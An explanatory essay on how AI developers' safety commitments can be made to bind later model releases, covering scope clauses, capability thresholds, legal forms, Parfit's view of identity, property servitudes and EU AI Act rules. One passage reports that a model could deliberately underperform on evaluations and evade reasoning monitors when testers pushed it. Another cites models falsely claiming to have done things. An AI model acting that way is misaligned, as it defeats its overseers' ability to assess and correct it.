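# Binding successive AI model releases to earlier safety commitments

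## What a safety commitment is and how a new release can escape it

A safety commitment is an AI developer's statement, legally enforceable or not, that it will or will not do something to limit the harm its models could cause. Some commitments concern one model, such as a company's promise that its new chatbot will refuse to write malware. Others concern a practice, such as testing each model before release for its ability to help someone build a biological weapon. Developers often replace their models within months, so a promise that customers or governments relied on may soon apply only to a model that hardly anyone uses. Binding successive releases means making the commitment also apply to any model or version the developer releases afterward, whatever its name or design.

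A company's models can gain dangerous abilities quickly. OpenAI grades these abilities on its own scale, where "High" is serious and "Critical" is the highest level. GPT‑5.3‑Codex, a coding model launched in February 2026, was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, according to the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that GPT‑6 Astra, launched seven months later, had reached Critical. Safeguards adequate for the February model could easily be too weak for Astra.

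### The parts of a commitment

A complete commitment specifies who makes it, who can hold the maker to it, which models it covers, how long it lasts, and what follows a breach. Developers often leave some of these out. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said it would wait 14 days before using newly trained AI to research future models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It is clear who made the promise and which models it covers, including ones Anthropic has not yet designed. But the company made the promise to the public at large, and Scripps News reported no end date and no penalty. If Anthropic cut the wait to three days next year, critics could complain, but it is hard to see who could do more. Regulators and investors can sometimes act against a misleading public statement, but a company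 that openly changes its mind has not obviously misled anyone.

In 2023, leading AI developers gave the White House pledges that they intended to follow until regulations on the same issues came into force, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The pledges had no consequence for companies that broke them. Soon after the announcement, Ee and O'Brien wrote in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that it was unclear how forceful such pledges would be without legislation behind them.

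### What changes between releases, and what stays

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A new model usually has new weights, and the developer may also have changed the training data, the safeguards around the model, the product features and the name. Safeguards include filters that screen requests and monitors that can stop a task. OpenAI changed all of these between GPT‑5.6 Sol and GPT‑6 Astra. It altered the mix of data in the first stage of training and the grading in a later stage, when the model learns from rewards. It extended monitoring for unauthorized behavior to all outside use in which Astra operates tools, and it limited the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, on a set of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden hacking help, Sol refused 59% of requests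 and Astra refused 91.5%.

Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI looks for misconduct partly by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Astra has more control over that reasoning than Sol had and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected. OpenAI stressed that these were adversarial tests and that Astra violates security restrictions less often overall. If OpenAI had promised that "Astra will be at least as safe as Sol", it would have kept that promise on refusals but broken it on monitoring. Nobody could say whether it had kept the promise as a whole unless the promise specified how to measure safety.

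The company normally survives from one release to the next, along with most of its staff, its internal committees and parts of its code. Safeguards carry over too. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out risk thresholds and the protections that go with them, OpenAI expected most releases to need few new safeguards. A commitment can be tied to the things that carry over, but a filter that worked on one set of weights may not work on another, so someone has to test it again on the new model.

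### Promises about models that do not yet exist

Safety commitments usually identify future models by what they can do, because a developer cannot name a model it has not built. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Holden Karnofsky calls these promises "if-then commitments", a term he credits to another paper. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and it will delay release or further development if it needs time to add them.

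In Karnofsky's worked example, the "if" part, which he calls a tripwire, is a model's ability to guide a malicious person through making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon, with a substantial chance of success. He suggests this might mean, for example, a chance above 10% for someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. Under the "then" part, the developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither release the model nor keep it.

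A commitment in this form does not depend on the model's name, design or release year, so it suits a line of products well. The form is now standard. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers twelve companies' policies and lists capability thresholds, security for model weights, safeguards on release and conditions for halting release among their shared elements.

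OpenAI's Astra model tested one of these promises. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that a model would be Critical in cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it could plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only the goal. If a model reached that level, the company would halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had such abilities, and slowed work on the model, as its framework required. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, reports that the company had paused one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest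 planned run on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on August 28, confirmed on September 1 that Astra was Critical, and released the model on September 3.

So a sentence written well over a year earlier did affect a model that it did not name. The size of the effect is harder to judge, because the two-week pause also followed a separate incident in which AI agents taking a hacking test had broken into an outside party's systems. OpenAI might have paused for that reason alone. Smaller-scale work also continued under stricter controls, so the "halt" was not complete. That may be consistent with the framework, which called for a halt only until the company had specified the right safeguards. But OpenAI itself decided when it had specified them and that they were good enough for release.

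The "if" is a weak point in any such promise, because a model that looks harmless in testing may do better with different prompts, further training or extra tools. Karnofsky therefore recommends a buffer, with safeguards introduced when tests show the capability is near. OpenAI did something like this with GPT‑5.3‑Codex, which it treated as High without definitive evidence that it was. The drawback is that the developer may never find out whether the model crossed the threshold. Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, gives an example in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In May 2025 the company switched on stronger protections against weapons misuse because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, despite a well-resourced randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A threshold that seems precise on paper can leave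 a wide range of uncertain cases, and the developer usually decides how to classify a new model within that range.

### Four ways out

Suppose a developer called Harrow sells a chatbot called Finch. Both are invented.

Harrow, a hypothetical AI company, announces that Finch 2 will never give instructions for hacking. In October it launches Finch 3, which does. Harrow has broken no promise, because its scope clause (the words that say which models, products, companies and dates a commitment covers) named only Finch 2. Other gaps in scope can be much less obvious. The July 2023 White House pledges covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company could have released one model after another just behind the leader without the pledges ever applying. OpenAI's framework is broader and covers any new or updated deployment that might plausibly cross a threshold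 and has risks that an existing safeguards report does not address. But if OpenAI compresses or fine-tunes a model it has already found to be below its High threshold, the result ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to think its capability has risen significantly. This exception is a sensible way to save effort, but it could let a later model escape the commitment.

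A developer can escape a broader promise by rewriting it. Harrow's policy is that no Finch model will go on sale without thirty days of outside testing, but Finch 4 is running late. On Monday Harrow publishes a new version of the policy that requires only ten days, and on Thursday it launches Finch 4 in compliance with that version.

Real rewrites are seldom so crude, and people disagree about how much they matter. OpenAI's earlier framework allowed the release only of models whose risk score, after safeguards, was "medium" or below. The 2025 version dropped the medium level and allows the release of a model rated High once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The two rules are more similar than they look, because the old score already took safeguards into account, though Fortune (2025) presented the change as a marked loosening. A clause about rivals is a clearer change. It lets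 OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protections, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully add to the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival.

Anthropic went further by dropping its commitment to bring the risk from its own models down to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the ninth version since September 2023 and the fifth of 2026, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations if other companies do not. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and argues that rigid promises about a fast-changing field can tie a company to measures that do little for safety. *Anthropic's RSP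 v3.0*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, narrowly supports the change. It argues that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that nobody will follow in practice, though other companies may use the change as an excuse.

Even if Anthropic's rewrite was wise, anyone who had relied on the old text to govern the next model could no longer do so. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause at specified danger thresholds (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

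Harrow could also keep the wording of its policy but reinterpret it. The policy requires an outside test "before any major release", but Harrow could give Finch 5 to two million subscribers and call this a preview rather than a release. A real dispute of this kind followed the launch of GPT‑5.3‑Codex, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had failed to follow its own framework (Fortune, 2026). The framework requires safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself before OpenAI uses a model rated High in cybersecurity at large scale inside the company. The risk description beside this requirement refers to the danger such a model poses "in conjunction with" an ability to act alone over long periods. The requirement could therefore apply to every model rated High in cybersecurity, or only to those that also have this ability. OpenAI, which wrote the framework, called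 the wording ambiguous. Under the framework, an internal OpenAI committee settles doubts about which models are covered.

Finally, Harrow sells Finch to Corran, which takes the weights, the code and the brand, removes the filters and launches Finch 6. Corran never made the promise, and Harrow, which did, no longer controls Finch. Something similar can happen without a sale when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone who downloads them can undo the training that made the model refuse harmful requests. Mistral, a French developer that publishes weights, regards customers' control over its models as a benefit, and told Axios that the businesses using them decide how to fine-tune them and which safety controls to build in.

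### The legal forms

A company can use any of the four moves to escape a promise on its website. Several legal forms of commitment are stronger, and they differ mainly in who creates the duty and who can enforce it.

A contract is an agreement that a court will enforce between its parties. Neither party can change it alone unless its terms allow that, and outsiders usually cannot sue to enforce it. A statute is a law that a legislature passes. It binds everyone it describes, including companies that never agreed to it or did not exist when it passed.

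An undertaking is a company's formal promise to a court or regulator, which can enforce it. In a commitment decision, a regulator makes promises offered by a company legally binding, usually closing a case in return. Both begin with the company's offer, so the company has considerable influence over the wording.

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and a court can impose one over a company's objection. A consent order settles a case on terms the company has accepted, and a court or an agency can issue it. Contempt is disobeying a court order or breaking an undertaking to a court. Judges can punish it with fines and, in some cases, prison.

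These forms protect most against rewriting and reinterpretation, because the developer no longer has the final say over what the text says or means. They protect less against narrow scope. If a court orders Harrow to stop Finch 2 from giving hacking instructions, and the order mentions only Finch 2, Harrow's lawyers can argue that it doesn't cover Finch 3.

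## How binding a product line differs from binding a person

Harrow's argument about Finch 3 would not work for a human being. If a court orders a locksmith to stop teaching burglars, he can't argue a year later that the order covered only his former self. The law treats him as the same person for as long as he lives, so an order or promise that names him covers his future conduct without a scope clause. Finch 2 and Finch 3, by contrast, may share little more than a maker and a name.

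| | A person who promises | A line of AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty | The person | The developer, because a model has no duties in law |
| Who has to perform | The same person | The developer's staff, through a model that may not have existed at the time of the promise |
| Memory | The person usually remembers promising | A new model has information about the promise only if its training or instructions supply it |
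| Motive | Conscience, reputation, fear of penalties | The model has the dispositions its developer trains into it; the company has commercial and legal motives of its own |
| Change over time | Gradual, and only partly under the person's control | The developer designs the successor and picks the launch date |
| Number | One | Several versions on sale at once, and any number of copies |
| Penalty | Damages, fines or prison | The company pays; withdrawing a model hurts only the company and its customers |

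A promise about Finch resembles a carmaker's promise about brakes, because the duty rests on the company rather than the product. A person who makes a promise usually feels some pull to keep it, even when nobody is checking. Harrow's staff may feel that pull, but Finch 3 will behave as promised only if they train and test it to do so. They have to do this again for Finch 4, so Harrow can break the promise through neglect alone.

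A developer can design its next model, which makes a safety commitment both easier to keep and easier to evade. OpenAI got Astra to refuse far more of the hacking requests in its test than Sol had, whereas a person who swears to control his temper can only try. A developer that knows how to train for a trait therefore has less excuse than a person for losing it. But a developer can also build a successor that falls just outside the wording of its promise, which a person cannot do.

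Several versions of a model can also be in use at once. When Harrow launches Finch 3, Finch 2 may still be running inside thousands of customers' products. A commitment that covers only "our latest model" would allow Harrow to fix a dangerous flaw in Finch 3 and leave it in Finch 2, where anyone could still exploit it.

Commitments are even harder to keep once weights are published, because Harrow can't patch, monitor or withdraw copies on other people's computers, and downloaders can train the refusals away. Any promise that those copies will stay safe therefore depends on how strangers behave. Harrow can still make promises about its own conduct before publication, such as testing each model on the assumption that somebody will remove the safeguards.

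### Parfit's successive selves

People change too, and some philosophers have asked whether a promise can bind someone who has changed enough. Derek Parfit's *Later selves and moral principles* (1973) distinguishes two views of what makes someone the same person over time. On the Simple View, identity is a deep, all-or-nothing fact, while on the Complex View it consists only of bodily and psychological continuity.

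The psychological part starts from direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or keeping a character trait. Parfit called these links "connectedness", which comes in degrees, and called a chain of them "continuity". A woman of seventy may remember nothing of a particular day when she was ten, but on each day in between she remembered the day before. Parfit compared a person to a nation. Once historians know how far the Norman Conquest disrupted England's people and institutions, they have no further fact to discover about whether the nation survived.

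Parfit then assumed that when a morally important fact holds to a lesser degree, it is more plausible to claim that it matters less. If the Complex View is right, it becomes more plausible that a later self, weakly connected to the one who promised, is not bound by the earlier self's commitments. Parfit did not think this followed strictly, because someone could accept the Complex View and still believe that later selves inherit commitments, as some people believe that children inherit their parents'. He was similarly cautious in *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984), where he held that both the extreme claim that past commitments never bind us and its denial are defensible.

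A promise involves the identities of both its maker and its recipient, and Parfit found an asymmetry between them. A recipient can ask for a promise in the form "I shall help you, and all of your later selves", which works because people can certainly promise to help third parties. It is less clear that a maker can promise on behalf of his own later selves, since arguably people can bind only themselves.

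Parfit's best-known example is a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit vast estates in several years. As a socialist, he plans to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her, and tells her to regard the man who asks as a corrupted later self. In middle age, he asks her to let him revoke the document.

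Normally the person who received a promise can waive it, whatever its wording. Similarly, a general who orders an attack at dawn and tells his troops to ignore any later order can still call off the attack. The wife in Parfit's example can consider herself still bound only if, in some sense, the man releasing her is not the man she made the promise to. Parfit thought she could sincerely and reasonably believe this.

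Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replied that the example breaks Parfit's own rule that one self cannot bind another, because the young man signs away land that will belong to his later self. The wife has aged too, and if twenty years have made her a new self, she is no longer bound by her promise or her marriage vows.

Palmer, in *Parfit, the Reductionist View, and Moral Commitment*, objected that people ask for promises because they expect each other to change. In his example, a despairing artist is about to jump off a bridge when a rich patron offers to make his career in return for a promise of help if the patron ever needs it. Years later the artist is famous and the patron is destitute. On Parfit's view, Palmer argued, the artist could say that neither party to the promise still existed. This may be unfair to Parfit, since the artist presumably remembers the bridge and the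 patron well. But Palmer's general point does not depend on the example, because a promise that weakened as its maker changed would be least useful when the recipient needed it most.

Palmer found Parfit's account of identity largely convincing and looked for a practical reason to hold people to their word anyway. Korsgaard had offered one in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*. She argued that even if no deep fact makes me the person who will occupy my body next year, I have practical reasons to regard that person and myself as the same agent. Course notes from Pomona College, *Korsgaard's Kantian view of personal identity* (1999), point out that one can therefore accept Parfit's metaphysics and still reject his ethical conclusions.

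### What carries over to companies and models

When Harrow promises that "every Finch model we release will refuse to give hacking instructions," the company is making a promise about models it will make, which does not require Finch 2 to bind Finch 3. Even on Parfit's view, people can make promises about things other than themselves. If the models made the promises, Parfit's argument would let developers escape earlier commitments with each launch, because a successor with new weights and new training data might have only weak connections to its predecessor.

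The company itself can change greatly as founders leave, the board turns over and plans reverse, so it is closer to Parfit's nation than to a single human life. The law treats the company as a legal person, which keeps its debts and contracts when its people change. This is a useful convention, and it fits Korsgaard's reasoning even better than the human case does. Few banks would lend to a company whose obligations weakened each time an executive resigned. Companies still sometimes try to escape their obligations by changing identity, as X Corp did when it argued that Twitter "no longer exists". A buyer that takes a developer's assets without the company itself raises a separate problem.

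The Russian's legal device also suits AI developers. He expects his future self to have different motives, so he signs a document that he can't revoke without his wife's consent. A developer that expects competition to erode its caution can likewise give someone else a veto by putting its promise in a contract or giving an undertaking to a court. A developer that only publishes a policy can revoke it without anyone else's consent.

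Beck's objection has less force here because companies routinely bind their future managers, for example by issuing thirty-year bonds. The objection still raises a practical worry, close to Karnofsky's, that today's managers may commit their successors to measures that turn out to be useless.

Ordinarily, only the recipient of a promise, or someone the recipient has authorized, can waive it. When a developer rewrites its own safety policy, it releases itself. This is easier when the promise was made to the public at large, because no particular member of the public has the authority to grant or refuse a release. With a commitment to a named customer or regulator, the developer at least has someone to ask for one.

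Parfit foresaw that people might invent new selves to dodge their obligations. A bank robber could say that only his past self robbed the bank this morning, but others could more plausibly reply, "It was you". Such insincerity is usually obvious in people. A developer like Harrow has a better excuse, because Finch 3 may really differ from Finch 2 in almost every technical respect, and Harrow chose to make it different. The reply has to be that Harrow made a promise about its models in general, and whether it did depends on what it wrote.

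### Burdens on land and on goods

Contracts and court orders normally put duties on particular people. The law can also attach a burden to a thing, so that it binds whoever owns the thing next. The classic case is *Tulk v Moxhay*, which the High Court of Chancery decided in 1848. Forty years earlier, Tulk had sold the garden in London's Leicester Square to a man named Elms, who promised for himself and later owners to keep it as an open garden. After several more sales, Moxhay bought the land and wanted to be free to build on it. His deed contained no such promise, but he admitted he had known of Elms's promise when he bought the land.

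The Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, upheld an injunction against him. Without such a rule, he reasoned, nobody could safely sell part of their land, because a later buyer might make the rest worthless. Elms could also have bought the garden at a price lowered by the promise and sold it the next day for more to someone free to ignore the promise.

Two limits on the rule would matter for AI. In *London County Council v. Allen*, the English Court of Appeal held in 1914 that the rule does not apply if the seller has kept no land for the restriction to protect. Earlier judges had also declined to extend the rule to promises to do something, rather than to refrain from it. Like the council, most people who want an AI developer to keep its word have a public concern but no property for the promise to protect. Many safety commitments also require action, such as testing each model before release.

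For movable goods, which lawyers call chattels, courts have mostly refused to go even that far. D'Onfro (2024), in *Contract-Wrapped Property*, traces this history in American law. In a 1907 case, a discount reseller bought drugs from a wholesaler, knowing that the manufacturer had imposed price controls on its wholesalers. A federal appeals court held that the controls did not pass to the reseller with the drugs. Zechariah Chafee, a law professor, opened the modern debate in 1928 by asking why goods should differ from land, and suggested that courts might find such restrictions on goods reasonable.

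There have been exceptions. In *Pratte v. Balatsos* (1957), a defendant cited one of Chafee's later articles in asking the New Hampshire Supreme Court to overrule its earlier decision. The court refused and quoted Chafee's 1928 article. In 1959 a California court enforced a promise to repackage damaged Kraft fruit salad against a second buyer who had sold it in the original containers. D'Onfro observes that the few successful cases tend to involve a seller's brand or reputation. In England, judges held a ship's buyer to an earlier owner's charter in 1926, but another judge declined to apply that decision in 1958.

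The main objections to personal property servitudes are that buyers would have to investigate the history of everything they bought, that past owners would control the future, and that outsiders could bear some of the costs. Klerman and Bechtold, in *Personal Property Servitudes Revisited*, answer the first by proposing that registries and new technology could warn buyers. D'Onfro opposes such servitudes but finds them returning through contract law. For example, Tamko, which makes roofing shingles, puts its terms on the packaging and claims, with repeated success in court, that they bind homeowners who did not buy the shingles themselves.

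A burden of this kind would suit published weights, because the same model passes from one user to another and each could be under a duty not to remove its safeguards. Developers already try to do something similar through license terms. Courts have read copyright law in ways that make such terms workable for ordinary software, but it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights. Developers can easily put notice of the duty on a download page, but a copy passed on privately may come without it.

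None of this would help with the next release. *Tulk* concerned a garden that stayed the same when its owner changed. When Harrow replaces Finch 2 with Finch 3, it is still the owner but has a newly trained model, which a burden attached to Finch 2's weights would not cover and a duty on Harrow would. When Corran buys Finch and builds Finch 6 from it, both the owner and the model have changed, so Corran needs its own duty that extends to the models it makes.

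### Promises that a model makes

Suppose a customer asks Finch 2 whether future versions will also refuse to write malware, and Finch 2 replies, "Yes, I promise that every Finch will." Finch 2 cannot guarantee this, because it has no control over how Harrow trains its successor.

Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) study promises of this general type in *Empty Commitments*. They define an empty commitment as a promise of later action that nothing in the model's tools or setup can carry out, such as "I'll remind you tomorrow" from a chatbot that runs only when the user writes. They tested models on 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and similar favors. When the models had no tools and no information about their own setup, four small open-weight models made empty promises or falsely claimed to have done something in 45.9% of responses, compared with 4.4% for OpenAI's GPT‑6.1 Sol. Telling the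 small models what they could and could not do cut their failures nearly in half.

One type of failure is a promise that somebody else will act. Tang and colleagues rely on the standard principle in the theory of commitments that an agent cannot directly commit another agent. They treat "a colleague will call you back" as empty unless the model can pass the request to a person, for example by opening a support ticket. They did not test promises about successors, but the same reasoning applies. If Finch 2 could send the customer's request to Harrow's staff, and they accepted it, Harrow would have made a real commitment.

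Even promises that a model can keep may not last through one conversation. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) had models promise a task to one member of a team and then had someone else cancel it. Without a policy on who could cancel, GPT‑6.1 Sol dropped the task in 83% of runs when a colleague directly told it to, and a mid-sized Qwen model did so in 89%. A smaller Qwen model made the opposite mistake, carrying out the task in 69% of runs after the person it had promised had cancelled it. Adding a one-paragraph policy largely stopped the larger models from dropping tasks wrongly, but it did not fix the smaller model's mistake. The reliability of a model's promise therefore depends on its training and instructions, and a new release can change both.

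A model's statement can still have legal consequences for the company that deploys it. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable for wrong advice its website chatbot gave about bereavement fares, rejecting the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A customer who relied on Finch 2's assurance might try a similar argument against Harrow, though a vague assurance about unbuilt products would probably be harder to rely on than a specific statement about a fare. Any remedy would be against Harrow.

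Some developers publish a document describing the character and behavior they intend their models to have, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude or OpenAI's Model Spec. The developer uses the document in training, for example by grading a model's answers against it. If it trains the next model on the same document, the text helps to shape that model too. Finch 2's assurance to a customer would have no such effect unless someone at Harrow happened to put it into the training material.

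The document still only describes what the developer wants. Harrow could delete the passage on malware the week before it trains Finch 4, or keep the passage and train the model badly. To bind later models, Harrow would have to promise that it will train each of them on the document, say which passages it will not weaken, and let someone test the result.

### Which later model counts as the same one

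Philosophers disagree about what a user of a language model is talking to, which matters if a commitment covers "Finch" without defining it. Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that what the user talks to is best understood as a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than as the model in the abstract or the hardware. Such an entity would be far too short-lived to carry a safety commitment. Loi (2026) surveys the alternatives in *This Is So Claude!*, including an account on which a change of model ends the entity even if the conversation continues. Another group of researchers lists six possible boundaries for an AI "self", including the weights, the lineage and the character.

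Loi's proposal starts from users' sense that an unfamiliar reply is "so Claude". If controlled tests showed that people could recognize such replies without seeing the name or the familiar catchphrases, the best explanation might be a real and stable character. Loi presents this as an unconfirmed hypothesis. Such a character could appear in different underlying systems, and a given system could lose it. This gives some support to the idea that a document describing a model's intended character could carry traits from one release to the next. It also suggests that character is a poor test of which models a promise covers. Finch 3 might keep all of Finch 2's charm but lose its refusals, and a rival's imitation could sound just like Finch even though the rival had promised nothing.

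Loi also describes an account by Ferrario on which an AI system remains the same system only while its level of trustworthiness is unchanged. That may be sensible for some purposes, but it would badly weaken a scope clause, because a commitment that covered only "the same system" would not apply to a less trustworthy successor.

Shkrob (2026), in *A Structural Framework for Succession*, treats the problem mathematically. Each version of a system is a point, each modification is an arrow to a later version, and a trait such as honesty may have no descendants, one, or several after a modification. Suppose Harrow makes two copies of Finch 2 and adapts one for homes and the other for offices. Shkrob proves that if swapping the two would leave the whole technical description unchanged, any rule based on that description alone must count both as successors or neither. Somebody has to choose between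 them on other grounds, which Shkrob calls a governance decision.

A safety commitment seldom requires choosing a single model as the successor. Two people can't both be the sole heir to an estate, but a rule against helping hackers can cover two models at once, as well as a third that Harrow trains from scratch and sells in their place. Technical descent doesn't settle which models are covered, so the parties have to decide. If they leave the question open, Harrow will decide it at launch, when it has a finished product to sell.

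## Wording a commitment so that it covers later models

Harrow can settle in advance which models a commitment covers by writing a scope clause. Suppose it promises that its models will refuse to help with hacking, and that Finch 2 is the model on sale at the time. There are six common ways to write the clause, and each leaves a different gap.

### Six kinds of scope clause

The narrowest clause names one model, as in "Finch 2 will refuse." It doesn't cover Finch 3, and even its coverage of Finch 2 is uncertain, because a developer can change a model's weights or instructions and keep the name. Many developers let customers' software request a standing name, such as "finch-latest", that always leads to the current version. A promise attached to the standing name would cover each new version until Harrow retired the name.

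A family clause, such as "all Finch models will refuse", covers successors that Harrow has not yet designed. But Harrow chooses the names, so it could avoid the clause by selling its next model as Wren. Defining the family by descent as well as name would help, if somebody records which models were built from which. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can follow voluntarily to show they comply with EU law, includes a form for recording this. A developer lists the versions the form covers and any earlier general-purpose models it modified to make the new one. The developer also keeps old copies of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market.

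A threshold clause covers any model above a stated level of computing power or ability, whatever its name. Under the EU's AI Act, if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), regulators presume that the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. Developers can estimate this number before training starts, but it is a rough guide to danger. Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's answers, can give the small model much of the larger one's skill with far less computation.

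Thresholds based on ability measure the danger more directly, but a developer may argue that its safeguards keep a model below the threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reject that argument, because a model with safeguards still poses risks that someone must keep assessing. A private clause could also rule out the argument by requiring testers to switch off the safeguards.

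A threshold tied to the industry frontier, like the one in the White House pledges, moves as the leading models improve, while a fixed compute threshold eventually covers models that have become ordinary. The AI Act combines the two approaches. The developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP can try to show that the model does not match the most advanced ones, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold as covered.

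Other clauses cover an existing model and any "substantially modified" version, wording that California also uses to trigger some publication duties. If nobody defines "substantially", Harrow can split a large change into ten small ones and call each one minor. Measuring the change from the last version that outsiders tested, rather than from the last release, would prevent this. A model trained from scratch is not a modified version, so the clause has to mention new models separately.

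The broadest clause covers every model the company releases, but depending on the definitions, "releases" may leave out previews and "the company" may leave out a subsidiary. The European Commission has a useful list of what counts as putting a model on the market. It includes offering the model for the first time as a download, through an API, inside a chatbot or phone app, or as a copy on a customer's own machines. It also includes internal use that is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights.

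A commitment that covers every model may be weaker than one that covers only the most capable. Harrow may be willing to give its most capable model thirty days of outside testing, but not a tiny model that sorts email. If it has to make the same promise for both, it may offer only five days. A clause covering every model therefore suits duties that take little effort for harmless models, or that increase with a model's risk.

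Finally, in a no-worse clause, a developer promises that a later model will be at least as safe as an earlier one on a stated measure. How strict the clause is depends on which earlier model is the baseline. Suppose Finch 2 helps with 5% of the hacking requests in a test, and the clause allows one percentage point of slack because scores vary by chance. If Harrow compares each model with the one before, Finch 7 could help with 10% and still comply. If it always compares with Finch 2, the limit stays at 6%. Even a fixed baseline can mislead, because a much more capable Finch 7 could match Finch 2's score and still do far more damage in the cases where it helps.

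### Five releases under each clause

Suppose Harrow trains Finch 2 with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then makes five more releases. Finch 2.1 is a patched version, and Finch 2 Code is a version tuned for programming. Wren is a small model distilled from Finch 2 using 10²⁴ FLOP. Finch 3 is a larger model with 10²⁶ FLOP of new training. Harrow Desk is an agent product in which an unmodified Finch 2 operates the customer's computer.

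| Models the clause covers | Finch 2.1 | Finch 2 Code | Wren | Finch 3 | Harrow Desk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finch 2 | Arguable | Arguable | No | No | Probably |
| All Finch models | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Probably |
| Any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, for the model inside |
| Any model that can complete a stated hacking task | If it can | If it can | If it can | If it can | If it can, and its tools may help |
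| Any substantially modified version of Finch 2 | Probably not | Probably | Arguable | No | Arguable |
| Every model Harrow releases | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| No later Harrow model may do worse than Finch 2 on a refusal test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | If testers run the whole product |

Wren is the easiest model for a commitment to leave out, because it has a new name, new weights and a small training budget. It may still be dangerous if Harrow passed on Finch 2's skills without its refusals. The safest way to include it is to write a clause that depends on what a model can do, or one that covers every model.

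Harrow Desk has the same weights as Finch 2, but it can act as well as write. If Harrow had promised only that its models would never "give hacking instructions", an agent that broke into a computer without explaining how would arguably comply, even though the scope clause would cover it. Whoever drafts a commitment for a line of products therefore has to consider new kinds of behavior as well as new models.

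### When European regulators treat a model as the same one

The AI Act imposes duties on whoever puts a general-purpose model on the European market, so the European Commission has had to decide when a changed model is still the same model. Its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, and according to their timetable, its power to issue fines took effect on August 2, 2026.

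The Commission considers a model to begin with its large pre-training run, in which it learns general abilities from a great deal of data. Anything the developer later makes from that run counts as the same model, whether it does so before or after the model goes on sale. The Commission's April 2025 draft, summarized in the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*, proposed a narrower rule. A developer that used more than a third of the original computing power to change its own model would have created a new model, while smaller changes would have produced only a new version. The final text applies the one-third test only to outsiders, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). A developer can now use more computing power for later training than for the original run and still have the same model.

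Finch 2.1 and Finch 2 Code count as the same model as Finch 2, but Finch 3 is a new model because it had its own pre-training run. Harrow also keeps its duties for the copy of Finch 2 inside Harrow Desk, because a developer remains responsible for its own model when it builds that model into its own product.

For these four releases, Harrow can do little to escape its duties by calling a model new or old. A new model needs its own documentation. If it poses systemic risk, as Finch 2 and Finch 3 presumably do, Harrow also has to assess and reduce that risk throughout the model's life. An old model needs up-to-date documentation and continuing assessment. If Harrow had only made a promise about Finch 2, it would owe nothing for a model that counted as new. A private commitment can copy the European design by attaching duties to both new and old models.

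The answer matters more for Wren. If Wren is the same model as Finch 2, the systemic-risk duties cover it. If it is a separate model, Harrow would normally have only the lighter duties on documentation and copyright, because Wren's 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute is above the 10²³ threshold that the Commission uses to identify general-purpose models but well below the threshold for systemic risk. The Commission mentions distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where a model begins and ends, but its general rule does not clearly settle whether a small model with a substantial training run of its own is a separate model.

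Counting a retrained version as the same model may also help developers in one respect. The Act gives developers until August 2, 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 into compliance. Read literally, the guidelines could let a developer claim the 2027 deadline for a heavily retrained 2026 version of an old model, though the Commission might well resist this.

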